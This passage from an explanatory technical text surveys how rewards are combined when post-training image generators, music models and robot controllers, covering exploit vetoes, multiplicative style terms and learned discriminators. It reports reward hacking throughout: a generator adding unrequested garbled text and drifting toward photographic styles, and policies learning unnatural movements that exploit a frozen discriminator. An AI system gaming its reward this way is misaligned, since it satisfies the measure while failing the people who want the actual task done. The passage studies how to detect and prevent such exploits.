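A developer who knows the exploits can check for them during training. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first trained FLUX.2, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, with a preference model and checklists of whether the image followed the prompt. They then examined 205 failures and found two common exploits. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted toward photographic images when the prompt asked for another style. They wrote questions about both exploits for a vision-language model to answer during training.

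The veto cancels any positive preference reward when the checks detect an exploit. A preference score of 1.5 becomes 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. An image without a detected exploit gets no bonus. When Ban and colleagues instead added the checks as another reward, the model's win rate against the original FLUX.2 was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% with the veto. A model can earn an additive reward by satisfying the checks even if its images get worse in other ways.

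Even so, the model trained without exploit checks had a win rate of 64.2%. Averaging its weights with those of the model trained with the checks produced a model with a win rate of 66.0%. On a public leaderboard where people vote between images, the averaged model scored 1202 and the model without checks scored 1190, a difference smaller than the averaged model's margin of error. The checks may have prevented the two exploits without making the images better overall.

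A discriminator can learn any feature that separates the generator's images from the example images, so nobody has to list the exploits for it. But it also penalizes harmless differences, which a hand-written check can ignore.

Multiplication offers a middle course between a veto and a sum. *FMP* (2026), a method for controlling humanoid robots, multiplies the task reward by

$$b + (1-b)\,r_{\text{style}}$$

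where $r_{\text{style}}$ is a learned score for natural movement. If $b$ is 0.2, a completely unnatural movement keeps only 20% of its task reward. The floor $b$ gives the robot something to learn from before its movements look natural.

### Missing qualities and exploited discriminators

A task reward can make a quality common even if it is rare in the data. Suppose 1% of the examples have the quality, and the task reward adds 1 point for it. With $\ell$ as the discriminator's reward, the best policy produces the quality in 2.7% of its outputs at $w = 1$ and in 99.6% at $w = 0.1$.

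If the quality never occurs in the data, a discriminator can't distinguish it from an exploit. The earlier calculation with $-\log(1-D)$ applies to both, so a weight low enough to permit a new improvement worth 2 points also permits a new exploit worth 2 points, and only the task reward or a separate check can distinguish them.

The music model learned to recover from mistakes through the reward for chords that fit the melody, since the songs it trained on contained few examples of recovery. When Wu and colleagues abruptly moved a test melody up by six semitones, the model soon found chords that fit again. The discriminator did not penalize this because it scored only whether the chords looked like a real sequence.

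None of these projects deliberately used poor examples, so they don't show how much a good task reward could compensate for bad ones. Ma, Li and colleagues warn that their method will reproduce any bias or harmful content in the examples.

The discriminator can also miss patterns that are present in its examples. Real songs contain no invalid chord sequences, so an ideal discriminator would reject them, but the model began to produce them when Wu and colleagues removed all the rule-based penalties. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed the problem, with harmony at 0.488 and diversity at 25.1.

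Co-training didn't guarantee stability in image generation either. When Ma, Li and colleagues trained on the discriminator's scalar score alone, the generator collapsed after about 450 steps. The version that received the discriminator's gradient was still improving at 2,000 steps, but its results depended more on which discriminator they used. It did worst with one built on DINO, which they attribute partly to gradients that were easier to exploit and partly to the discriminator not seeing the prompt. Hiding the melody from the music discriminator did no such harm, because another reward already measured how well the music fit the melody.

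Robotics and animation researchers have run into the same problems. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) uses a gradient penalty to keep the discriminator from pushing a policy past the real data, as R1 does in the Dirac-GAN. *ASE* (2022) reuses a frozen discriminator when a character learns a new task, so the new task requires no more motion data. It also notes that policies trained against a fixed discriminator had often learned unnatural movements that exploited its quirks.
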